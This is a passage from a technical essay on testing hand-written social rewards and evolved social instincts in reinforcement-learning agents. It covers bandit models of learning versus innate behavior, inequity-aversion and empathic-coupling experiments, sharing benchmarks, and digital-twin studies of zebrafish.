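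Earlier models gave similar results. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) describes a "hiding effect", in which strong learning gives nearly everyone a good result whatever their genes, so selection can't act on the genetic differences. When the model included a penalty for learning, selection was again effective at making the behavior inborn. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017), simulated foragers inherited a skill that improved faster over the generations when they could learn which actions to take, and more slowly when they could also learn the skill itself.

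### How much the world must change

Learning is usually expected to last because the world changes. *The forces at hand* (Le, 2026) adds change to the 1987 model and works out how much is enough to preserve learning. In each generation, with probability $\psi$, the correct setting of one of the $L = 20$ connections flips. An organism whose genes fix that connection at the old setting cannot correct it, but one with a switch there can learn the new setting. Organisms can also take hints from successful members of the previous generation, which raises their chance of guessing each connection correctly above one half.

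If $F(q)$ is the average fitness of an organism with $q$ switches and the rest right, and $C(q) = F(q) - F(q+1)$ is the cost of one more switch, the advantage of having that extra switch is

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{\psi}{L}\big(F(q+1) - 1\big) - \Big(1 - \psi\,\frac{L-q}{L}\Big)\,C(q)$$

The first term, the benefit, is zero when $\psi$ is zero. So in an unchanging world, selection always works against learning once the wrong genes are gone, however easy the learning is. All 132 of Le's simulated runs in a static world were consistent with this. When the hints let organisms guess each connection correctly 90% of the time, selection began to favor learning at a threshold between a 2% and a 5% chance of change per generation. When guesses were correct 82% of the time, the threshold was between 12% and 18%. Populations with no hints usually lost the solution altogether before reaching such a threshold.

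Le's organisms copy from others and have no social reward. Even so, the result suggests that companions who demonstrate a behavior make having to learn it less of a disadvantage, so selection removes learning more slowly, though in a static world learning never becomes an advantage. The learning that remains may be largely due to chance. In one set of runs in a static world, after 3,000 generations 27.5% of the positions had become learnable switches in practically every organism, and the rest had become fixed genes. Random drift determined which positions became switches.

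### A choice between a safe arm and an uncertain one

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms all face the same problem. In a social test, agents in different lifetimes may meet very different companions, and one lifetime may be too short to find out what a companion is like. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analyzed this kind of uncertainty with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. The agent pulls one of two arms $T$ times, and those $T$ pulls are its lifetime. The safe arm always pays 0. The uncertain arm has an average payoff $\mu$ that stays the same for a whole lifetime but differs between lifetimes:

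$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(-1, \sigma_p^2), \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma_l^2)$$

The first expression means that $\mu$ is drawn from a bell curve centered on −1 with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, which measures how much worlds differ. The second means that each pull gives a reward of $\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma_l$. More noise makes $\mu$ harder to learn.

The uncertain arm is better when $\mu$ is above zero, which has probability $1 - \Phi(1/\sigma_p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This happens in about 2% of worlds when $\sigma_p = 0.5$ and about 31% when $\sigma_p = 2$.

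Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls the uncertain arm $n$ times to explore and then commits to whichever arm looks better. Its estimate of $\mu$ combines the average payoff it saw, $\bar r$, with its prior expectation of −1:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}$$

If $\hat\mu$ is above zero, the agent uses the uncertain arm for its remaining $T - n$ pulls. Otherwise it takes the safe arm and earns nothing more. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average, so the best number of them is

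$$n^\star = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\Big]$$

where $p(\hat\mu > 0)$ is the chance that the agent commits to the uncertain arm in a world with that $\mu$. For $n \geq 1$, the standard properties of bell curves turn the quantity in the outer brackets into

$$V(n) = -n + (T-n)\big[s\,\varphi(1/s) - \Phi(-1/s)\big], \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_l^2/n}}$$

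Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, and $s$ is how far the estimate typically moves away from −1 after $n$ pulls. An agent that never explores earns 0. Four cases show how the formula behaves:

| Difference between worlds, $\sigma_p$ | Noise, $\sigma_l$ | Lifetime, $T$ | Uncertain arm better | Best number of exploratory pulls | Average gain over never exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
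| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 31% | 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 31% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 31% | 17 | 12 |

In the first row there is no noise, so a single pull of the uncertain arm would reveal everything about it. That pull still isn't worth making, because the uncertain arm is so rarely better that a lifetime must last at least 237 pulls for checking to be worthwhile. In the third row the uncertain arm is better in almost a third of worlds, and an agent that knew $\mu$ would do far better than one that always plays the safe arm. But learning $\mu$ takes too long, so the best strategy is still to play the safe arm every time.

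The boundary between learning and not learning is sharp. With $\sigma_p = 2$ and $\sigma_l = 10$, the best number of exploratory pulls is 0 in a lifetime of 108 pulls and 8 in a lifetime of 109. Each exploratory pull gives up the same expected reward, but the results of one or two are much too noisy to change the agent's decision, so exploring is worthwhile only if the agent makes several pulls. Longer lifetimes and larger differences between worlds both favor learning.

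### Networks that learned not to learn

This analysis describes an ideal agent. Lange and Sprekeler trained neural networks to see whether an outer loop would find the same strategies. They used RL², a method in which slow reinforcement learning across many lifetimes produces an agent that learns quickly within one.

An RL² agent is a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and acts as a memory. At every step it receives its last action, the reward that followed and a signal for the time. Its weights do not change during a lifetime, so it stores what it learns about the current world in its activity, which is reset to a standard starting pattern when the next lifetime begins. Between lifetimes, the outer loop adjusts the weights and that starting pattern to increase reward. After 30,000 lifetimes, the weights may contain either a procedure for exploring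 and acting on the results or a fixed choice that does not depend on the results.

In RL², the outer loop supplies the learning procedure itself. Randomizing an RL² agent's weights would erase both its habits and its ability to learn, and it could not regain either within its lifetime, so it can't serve as the untrained learner in a single-lifetime test.

The trained networks largely matched the theory. Lange and Sprekeler tested them in worlds where the safe arm was always better and counted pulls of the uncertain arm as exploration. Networks from one region of the settings explored before settling on an arm, while those from the other region took the safe arm every time, even in worlds where the uncertain arm was better.

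Close to the boundary, a network's final strategy depended on its random starting weights. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in those weights, at settings where learning was slightly better than not learning. The networks split into two classes: those that never tried the uncertain arm, and those that explored by widely varying amounts. Each strategy is a local optimum, so small improvements to a network that never explores don't lead to one that does. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy.

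They then tried a grid world with three hidden goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, and both moved between lifetimes. Reaching a goal sent the agent back to the start, so once it had found a good one, it could return to it repeatedly. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. With longer lifetimes they searched for the medium reward, and with the longest they searched for the largest. Agents did worse when their test lifetime differed from the one they had trained with. For example, agents trained with short lifetimes still went straight to the small reward when they had plenty of time to search.

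*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) later found a similar trade-off in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. It compared what a network stores in its weights during training with what it picks up from a single prompt. In one task, each of 1,623 written characters had a hidden label. The prompt showed the label of the character in question, so the network could copy it or recall it from training. Networks relied on the prompt when labels changed often and the prompt was reliable, and tended to move the answers into their weights when labels were stable.

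As an exception, networks kept copying from the prompt when it was always right, even if the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that reading the prompt carried almost no penalty, or that so many labels were too hard to memorize. When they cut the number of characters to 100, networks relied on memory first and only later switched to the prompt. A stable world therefore isn't enough to make behavior inborn if learning it is easy and carries no penalty.

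### What to expect in a social test

Suppose the uncertain arm is sharing food with a new companion and the safe arm is eating alone. Sharing loses one unit on average, but some companions return more than they receive. If the outer loop selects for food, the table predicts that agents with lives of 100 encounters will never share, while agents with lives of 200 will try sharing with each companion about 17 times. An experimenter who gave Sympathy Reward to newborns from the first population might see no sharing and conclude that the reward specification was at fault. But the newborns may have inherited a policy that never tries sharing, so they never discover that it would be rewarded.

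Uniform worlds can produce the opposite error. If freeing the companion raises fitness in every training world, and the score counts behavior from birth, an agent that opens doors automatically loses no fitness by never checking whether the companion wants to come out. Its helpfulness is then poor evidence of the drive. Varying the companions' needs between lifetimes makes a fixed habit less advantageous, if agents can detect those needs and have time to respond.

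A third possibility is that the outer loop produces a better learner. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) models evolution as tuning a network's initial state and reports large gains in learning speed. It also notes that many social behaviors have both innate and learned parts, so a real outer loop could well produce a mixture of the two.

The split among the 1,000 networks shows that averaging across runs can mislead. If half the runs of an outer loop produce agents that always ignore companions and half produce agents that learn to help, the average will show a moderate amount of helping that no agent displays. Two laboratories with a handful of runs each could report opposite results from the same code. Experimenters should publish the result of every run and treat a large split as a sign that their settings lie near a boundary.

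### How far the bandit carries

The exact numbers will not transfer to a rich social world. Lange and Sprekeler's agents learn from the same payoff that the outer loop maximizes, whereas a drive like Sympathy Reward is meant to give the agent a different signal. A frequent social reward could make helping quick to learn even when its benefit to fitness is slow and noisy. Selection would then favor learning in more cases, an effect the bandit cannot represent.

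The bandit model also treats each lifetime as a separate problem. A social agent meets many companions, and what it learns from one may apply to the next, so the reward lost to exploring is spread over more encounters. Unlike bandit arms, companions also react to how the agent behaves. They may stop cooperating or learn to exploit a generous partner. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing world, the length of time conditions stay stable would play the role of the lifetime. If so, an agent whose companions change character every 50 encounters faces something like a 50-pull problem, however long it lives.

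The bandit model may also exaggerate how easily generosity becomes inborn. An agent that starts by sharing learns at every meal how its companion responds, whereas one that starts by eating alone learns nothing about its companion. If sharing is better on average, the agent can watch for bad companions at no extra loss, so there is less selection against its ability to learn.

Mayley raises a difficulty for large networks in particular. A learned behavior can become inborn only if a small change in the genes can produce a small step toward that behavior. Hinton and Nowlan's model meets this condition because each gene sets one connection. The condition may not hold when a compact genome specifies millions of weights indirectly. The genes for an inborn behavior might then never evolve, even if selection strongly favored it.

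## Experiments with hand-written social rewards and untrained learners

An outer loop cannot make anything inborn if every agent starts from random weights and passes nothing on. Several groups have run experiments with such agents, using social rewards they wrote themselves. None programmed Byrnes's Sympathy Reward in full, but their rewards are similar enough to show what a direct test involves and how it can mislead.

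### Envy and guilt over apples

The best-known example borrows its reward from economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they get less than others and when they get more. Their formula applies to one-off choices after which everyone gets paid at once. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to long games in which players collect rewards at different times. Agent $i$ learns from

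$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta\,\text{ahead}_i^t$$

$$\text{behind}_i^t = \underset{j \neq i}{\text{mean}}\,\big[e_j^t - e_i^t\big]_+, \qquad \text{ahead}_i^t = \underset{j \neq i}{\text{mean}}\,\big[e_i^t - e_j^t\big]_+$$

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r$ is the reward from the game, and $e_j$ is a running total of agent $j$'s recent rewards, in which older rewards count for less. $\lambda$ helps set how quickly rewards fade from this total. The brackets $[x]_+$ give $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and each mean is over all the other agents. The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for falling behind, as a crude model of envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for being ahead, as a crude model of guilt.

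The agent's guilt depends on how fast its running total fades. When an agent that is already ahead of everyone else collects one more apple, its running total rises by 1, and the extra guilt over the following steps adds up to $\beta/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is 0.5 if $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, but it is 1 if $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, which cancels the reward for the apple. A specification of guilt therefore needs to include $\lambda$ as well as $\beta$.

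Hughes and colleagues tested the reward in two games, each with five agents. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself and everyone's running total. An apple is worth 1, and an agent can fire a beam that subtracts 50 from another player's reward and 1 from its own. Each agent learns separately with A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together.

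In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Every episode starts with the river in this state, so somebody has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and each agent would do better to wait among the apples while the others clean.

In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples are nearby: 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If a group picks every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode, but an agent that leaves the last apple may lose it to another agent.

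Agents with neither envy nor guilt did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected a large harvest. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others for overharvesting, which was a very inefficient way to get cooperation because the group lost a great deal to fines.

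Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily agents learn from each reward. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon discovers that cleaning reduces its guilt, since cleaning creates apples for the others. In Harvest, guilt is a noisy signal because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, while a fine arrives just when somebody overharvests. According to their theoretical analysis, guilt works if the earliest learning produces several cooperators, and envy works if it produces defectors. If so, the effect of the reward depends partly on what a randomly initialized network learns first, and another learning algorithm might give a different result from the same reward.

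In one of their control runs, which resembles the sham reward described earlier, they delayed the envy or guilt signal so that it no longer coincided with the behavior that caused it. The signal's benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that the agents were learning from the connection between the signal and their actions, and not just exploring more because of the extra penalties.

They also built three small games in which two agents sit in separate rooms with a button. Guilty agents gave away apples from their own store, which could only reduce their harvest. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbor's apples, although they gained nothing. Purely selfish agents did neither, as theory predicts. These games are a useful check that the code produces the behavior the formula implies, though they have little to do with cooperation.

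The main weakness of the study as a test of a human drive is how it set the coefficients. Hughes and colleagues used a grid search over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. These values fit Fehr and Schmidt's argument that envy is stronger than guilt, but the hundredfold difference came from the search, not from measurements of people. The search is a mild form of selection across lifetimes, even though every agent started from random weights. The study therefore supports the claim that *some* amount of envy or guilt can produce cooperation in these games, but not that the human amount does.

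### The same reward in other hands

Later results with this reward have been less encouraging. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) used the same two games with two agents instead of five and a closely related learning algorithm. It also made Cleanup harder by having cleaning fail half the time. Pairs with inequity aversion earned 0.14 per step in Cleanup, against 0.12 for selfish pairs, and 0.43 in Harvest, against 0.49 for selfish pairs.

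Their own reward did better, with 0.31 in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest. For positive returns and two agents, it is

$$u = \big(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

where $R$ is an agent's future return, $a$ is how much the agent cares about its own return, and a lower $\rho$ makes unequal outcomes less attractive. Both agents ended up cleaning in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion and none under selfishness. But these coefficients also came from a search. It picked $a = 0.3$, so the agents cared more about their companion's return than their own, and it picked a different $\rho$ for each game (0.2 for Cleanup and 0.6 for Harvest). The Harvest comparison also used a single random seed. The study isn't a clean replication of the earlier one, since the number of agents, the learner and one of the worlds all changed. It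 does suggest that the success of inequity aversion depends on such details.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found a more serious problem by making the agents unequal. In their version of Harvest, five of the ten agents got a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five got 1.5. Inequity aversion punished the poorer agents for a gap they could do little to close, and they stopped moving. The richer agents took the remaining apples. A different fairness reward penalizes an agent when the ratio between its own reward and everyone else's departs from a target. Under this reward, the poorer agents attacked the richer ones with a beam that removed them from the game for 25 steps, which made the rewards more equal.

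Demir and colleagues' main fix was to measure each agent's running total against the highest and lowest values it had reached so far. They also let the experimenter set a separate fairness weight for each type of agent, and replaced global knowledge of everyone's rewards with information from nearby agents. With all three changes, both rich and poor agents cooperated more. Tests with only identical agents could not have revealed the original flaw, because an income gap among identical agents usually means that one of them is behaving selfishly. Testing whether a specification captures fairness therefore requires worlds where differences in income don't reflect differences in behavior.

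### Coupling one body to another

Envy and guilt compare incomes, whereas Sympathy Reward depends on how someone else is doing. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, came closer to it by linking an agent's reward to the state of its companion's body. Their agents are homeostatic, which means that they try to keep an internal quantity, here energy, near an ideal level. The drive $D$ measures how far the body is from that ideal, and the agent gets a reward when the drive falls:

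$$r_{t+1} = k\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The constant $k$ scales the reward, and $w$ is the coupling strength. Yoshida and Man used $w = 0.5$ in all their coupled agents.

The first world imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat or pass food at every step, while the other, the Partner, can do nothing. Each has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. For a coupled Possessor, feeding itself when hungry lowers the drive by 2.94, and feeding a hungry Partner lowers it by 1.47. The episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

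Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, with 20 runs each. The first had no coupling and could not see the Partner's energy. The second could see the energy but had no coupling, which they call cognitive empathy. The third had the coupling but could not see the energy (affective empathy), and the fourth had both. The learner was a small recurrent network trained for 25,000 steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

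Only the coupled agents learned to keep both animals alive. An agent that could see its Partner's hunger but got no reward for relieving it behaved much like one that couldn't see it. Coupled agents that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while those that could see it shared more selectively. The same pattern appeared in a corridor where the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it to the Partner, and in an open field where both agents could move and an exhausted or injured one had to wait for the other to feed it.

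A reward for a *change* in drive looks like the shaping rewards in Wiewiora's theorem, which never change the best long-run policy. If that were all it was, the coupling could not give the agent a lasting reason to help. Setting $\Phi = -kD$ separates the two parts:

$$k(D_t - D_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,k\,D_{t+1}$$

The part in brackets is a shaping reward. The rest is a small penalty at every step while either agent is in need. In these experiments $\gamma = 0.99$, so the penalty is 1% of the drive per step. Leaving aside what happens when an episode ends, only this penalty makes helping worthwhile in the long run, while the larger shaping reward affects how quickly the agent learns. For a Q-learning agent, suitable inherited value estimates could replace the shaping reward.

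### Reading the companion's face

The 2024 experiments gave the reward code the Partner's true energy, the shortcut mentioned earlier. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) had the agent estimate it instead. A fixed random network, identical in both agents, turns each agent's energy into a visible expression of five numbers. The Possessor observes its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to predict energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the result in place of the Partner's true drive.

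This is close to Byrnes's solution for $p$, in which a predictor that learned from the agent's own feelings responds to someone else's. As in his proposal, part of the reward function has to learn during the agent's lifetime. The simulation makes the problem easier in one respect, because both agents always show the same feeling in the same way.

The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor. Where there are two numbers, one is for when the Possessor saw the Partner's raw expression and the other is for when it saw the decoded version.

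| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's state, no coupling | 356 / 342 | 368 / 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 / 2,812 | 1,125 / 1,182 |

The left column shows the earlier result again under harder conditions. The right column is odd. Coupling through an untrained decoder should carry no information about how the Partner feels, yet the Partner still survived several times longer than without coupling. For agents with coupling only, the difference between a trained and an untrained decoder was smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and did not see it in the simpler food-sharing world. They suspect it arises because energy in the corridor is continuous.

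One possible explanation is that even a random network's output varies with its input. The Possessor's reward would then still change when the Partner ate, though by the wrong amount, and in some runs the change might happen to favor feeding. If so, the untrained decoder isn't a proper sham reward. Playing back rewards recorded in another agent's life would remove any link between the Possessor's reward and the Partner's eating.

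### When the caregiver leaves

In all of these studies, the agent receives the social reward throughout its life. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) removes it halfway through. In the basic task, an agent in a 5-by-5 grid receives 0.4 from a caregiver whenever it reaches a green square and loses 0.045 for every step forward. A four-step trip therefore yields a net reward of 0.22 while the caregiver is present and −0.18 after the caregiver has gone.

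The agents learned with PPO from ten different random starts. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agents soon stopped going to the green square. The penalty for moving helps explain why they unlearned the trip so quickly, since an agent could avoid it by staying still.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each situation and action. The agent's total reward is

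$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ comes from the environment, $R_s$ from the caregiver and $R_i$ from the second network. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterward. Agents with this network carried on after the caregiver left, and did as well as agents whose caregiver had stayed. They could also continue to learn. After growing up in grids with one obstacle, they practiced alone in grids with five and ended up clearly better than agents with frozen weights. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of agents that still had a caregiver.

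In another task, the learner had to help another player by picking up a boulder that blocked the player's path and moving it out of the way. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached its goal. Ordinary agents again stopped helping soon after the caregiver left, while agents with the internal reward continued, even in new grids.

This complicates the reward removal test. If an experimenter removed only the caregiver's reward from an agent with the second network, the agent would keep helping because it would be working for a learned copy of that reward. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the caregiver's reward had never mattered. A proper test has to remove $R_i$ as well, or remove the caregiver from the beginning of the agent's life.

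The study also shows that an innate specification may need to contain very little of a social behavior. Nothing in these agents' design concerns boulders or helping. They start life with a preference for the caregiver's reward and a mechanism for copying it, and presumably they would have learned to obstruct the other player if the caregiver had rewarded that. The copied reward can also be wrong. When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual data, the agents collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often, and some walked in loops.

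### From sixty instincts to a benchmark

The aintelope project has the most direct connection to Byrnes, though it has so far published the least about social instincts. Three people in Hamburg started it in the summer of 2022, in response to his call for researchers to reverse-engineer human social instincts. *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”*, their announcement, reports that they had collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources, and had built a toy world with a simple reinforcement learning agent. They wanted to show that a fairly small set of instincts could produce complex behavior in one agent, and then that a few instincts could produce prosocial behavior in groups. They also planned to check whether agents with instincts learn much faster than agents without them. They hoped their agents would behave as though they valued altruism or honesty.

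The aintelope team kept its code private because of its possible impact. The team's February 2024 status report, *aintelope project update*, lists hackathons, a simulated savanna, work on agents with several instincts, and a policy on hazardous information. It mentions experiments on fast learning and alignment but gives no results on social instincts. Volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when a grant began to support two members, Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas.

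Pihlakas later published a set of benchmarks with public code in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2025). Pihlakas credits several aintelope members as contributors to the code, and part of the funding came through the nonprofit company that the project had set up. The benchmarks test whether agents can keep food and water within healthy limits, balance several goals, avoid exhausting a food supply and share. They do not include a circuit like the one Byrnes proposed, so they are still not the experiment that aintelope announced.

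In the sharing test, two agents live in a small grid with a single food tile, and only one of them can eat at a time. Hunger lowers an agent's score, and the agent gets a cooperation score whenever the other one eats. The cooperation score rewards the desired outcome directly. It makes sense as a scoring rule, but it doesn't explain how the agent recognizes another individual and comes to care about its condition, which a theory of social instincts has to do.

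### Weak learners and poor worlds

When a proposed drive fails to produce the predicted behavior, its defender can say that the learner was too weak or that the world gave it no chance. This objection is often reasonable, and Pihlakas's results show how to examine it. Pihlakas tested three learning algorithms, DQN (a deep version of Q-learning), PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C), alongside two agents that cannot learn, one acting at random and one following hand-written rules. Each learning algorithm ran 100 times from scratch, for about a million steps per run. The table shows average scores when the layout of the world kept changing, using the best of several network designs for each algorithm.

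| Test | Random | DQN | PPO | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within healthy limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | 8.20 |
| Share one food tile | −87.45 | −81.79 | −88.87 | 41.50 |

The rule-following agents scored 41.50 on sharing, so a good solution exists. The learners did barely better than random behavior, or worse, even though the score included an explicit reward for cooperation. Their failure shouldn't be blamed on that reward, because the same algorithms also failed to manage their own food intake when they were alone. DQN wasn't a poor learner in general, since it could find food almost perfectly. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, the best sharing scores rose to −5.50 for DQN and −3.64 for PPO, which suggests that new layouts caused much of the difficulty.

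GPT-4o-mini, a more capable learner, scored 11.35 on sharing in a single trial, even though it is now an old language model. But it isn't an untrained learner, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about sharing. The agents in *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), which receive hand-written rewards for things like replies and emotional support, are also language models, so they aren't untrained either.

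Mathematics can sometimes show whether a failure comes from the reward or the learner. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, passing food always leaves the Possessor at some risk of going hungry, while eating removes that risk. Eating is therefore always the best action for an agent whose reward depends only on its own energy. A better learner would not have shared either, so the uncoupled agents' failure to share is due to their reward.

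That argument does not extend to the open field, where an agent may one day be injured and need the other to feed it. Even a selfish agent might therefore benefit from keeping its companion alive. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, extend this idea to argue that care need not be added by hand. They expect vulnerable, mortal agents with long planning horizons to find that other agents widen their own future options, and in time to treat reliable companions almost as part of themselves. They also outline a way to study this with reinforcement learning. The uncoupled agents in the field never learned to help, which is weak evidence against the idea. But injuries were rare (a chance of 0.0005 per step) and the benefit of a living rescuer could come much later, so a stronger learner might have discovered that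 helping pays off.

Before blaming a reward, an experimenter should show that some policy can earn a good score in the world, and that the learner can learn the same behavior when the reward for it is simple and direct. Hughes and colleagues did part of this by forcing agents to cooperate or defect and comparing their payoffs, which confirmed that both games had a cooperative outcome worth reaching. More runs also help, and they have become much faster. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such games, runs Harvest at about 790,000 steps per second with 4,096 copies in parallel and agents acting at random, compared with 3,700 for the original version.

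The objection also applies to the successes. In the food-sharing world, the Possessor has only two actions, and one of them feeds the Partner. A newborn agent acting at random will help about half the time, so it only has to learn to keep helping. Finding the boulder and moving it out of the way is harder, but the learner still has an action made for that purpose. These worlds may make prosocial behavior much easier to discover than it is for a child.

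### What a success establishes

A clear success shows that a reward is sufficient to produce a behavior in one world and with one kind of learner. If a search chose the reward's coefficients, the success shows this only for those values. It does not show that people have the reward. Guilt produced cleaning in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, and so did Wei and colleagues' mixture of altruism and fairness, so an observer can't tell from cleaning alone which of the two an agent has. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need worlds in which the two rewards produce different behavior, and evidence about what people or animals do in similar situations.

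A success also doesn't establish that the reward would work in a richer world, because most of these programs supply information that a real animal would have to extract from its senses. Even recognizing that another agent exists is still a research problem. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that watches a small grid containing a trained agent and a decoy that wanders at random. The system uses the weights of another trained agent as a guide to what purposeful behavior looks like. After 35 episodes it performed nearly as well as the agent it was imitating, which implies that it had learned to disregard the decoy. But the grid contained only those two, and the system could see all of it.

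Reading human feelings is even harder. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) argues for the same division of labor as the direct test, in which people supply the reward that evolution would have provided and the robot learns only what an individual would learn in its lifetime. Kingsford's reward combines programs that recognize emotion in faces and voices. On 437 short video clips, its output correlated at 0.491 with human judgments of how desirable each scene was. The face program recognized the right emotion 69% of the time, but the voice programs did so only about a third of the time. No robot has learned from this reward in the published work, and a capable learner might well exploit its mistakes.

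The largest difference between these experiments and Sympathy Reward is that the agents are never tempted to look away from a suffering friend. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, the Partner's hunger affects the Possessor's reward at every step, wherever the Possessor is and whatever it is doing, so the Possessor can relieve its discomfort only by feeding the Partner. A closer test would suspend this effect while the Possessor is turned away, and record whether it learns to carry food to the Partner or to stay at the other end of the corridor.

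## Comparisons with newborn animals

Researchers designed the worlds in those experiments around the behavior they hoped to see, and no animal took the same tests. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University instead starts with a controlled-rearing study, in which biologists raised newborn animals and controlled everything they saw. The group builds a replica of the animals' surroundings, which it calls a digital twin, in a video game engine. It places an untrained learner with a simple virtual body inside, lets it learn from what it sees, and then gives it the same test the animals took. Behavior depends on both experience and the learner, so if the experiences match, any remaining difference in behavior should come from the brain or the body.

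### Fish that prefer their own group

*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) copied a 2004 experiment on zebrafish. In that experiment, biologists kept young fish for several months among companions with one of two pigment types, then let each fish choose between a group that looked familiar and one that didn't. The fish strongly preferred the pigment they had grown up with, regardless of their own.

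The digital twin had eight artificial fish, four orange and four blue, and each color group grew up in its own small white virtual cup. Each fish saw through a forward-facing 64-by-64-pixel camera. At each step it could swim forward or stay put, and turn about two degrees to either side. All eight had the same network design but different random starting weights, and learned with PPO for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

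Their only reward was a form of curiosity, which pays an agent for being surprised:

$$r_t = k\,\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a compressed version of what the fish sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, $f$ is a network that predicts the next view, and $k$ sets the strength of the reward. A second network is trained to infer the action from two successive views, which favors compressed versions that keep what the fish's own movements affect. Nothing in the formula refers to other fish.

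For the test, McGraw and colleagues switched off learning and put each artificial fish alone in a tank with an orange shoal and a blue one. Both shoals made the same swimming motions without changing position, so only color distinguished them. Over 1,000 trials per fish, the fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time near the color they had grown up with, compared with 50% expected by chance. Five spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55% to 63%. When all eight shared one tank, every fish stayed closer to its own color.

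Curiosity left the fish with a preference for the familiar. In a bare white cup, the other fish were the least predictable things to look at, so a fish earned reward by following them, and it still had the habit when learning stopped. McGraw and colleagues think that fish that went on learning would keep chasing the unpredictable and would probably not come to prefer their own group. Many animals have an early learning window of this kind, but the window is itself an innate feature, so a specification that relies on one has to include when it closes.

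Eight fish from two cups is a small sample, especially as the four in each cup learned from one another. A larger study, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, tried four kinds of curiosity and compared 20 points in training with 20 days of zebrafish development. Biologists had found that real fish turn toward their neighbors according to a simple rule. With $N_1$ fish on one side and $N_2$ on the other, the chance of turning toward the first side is

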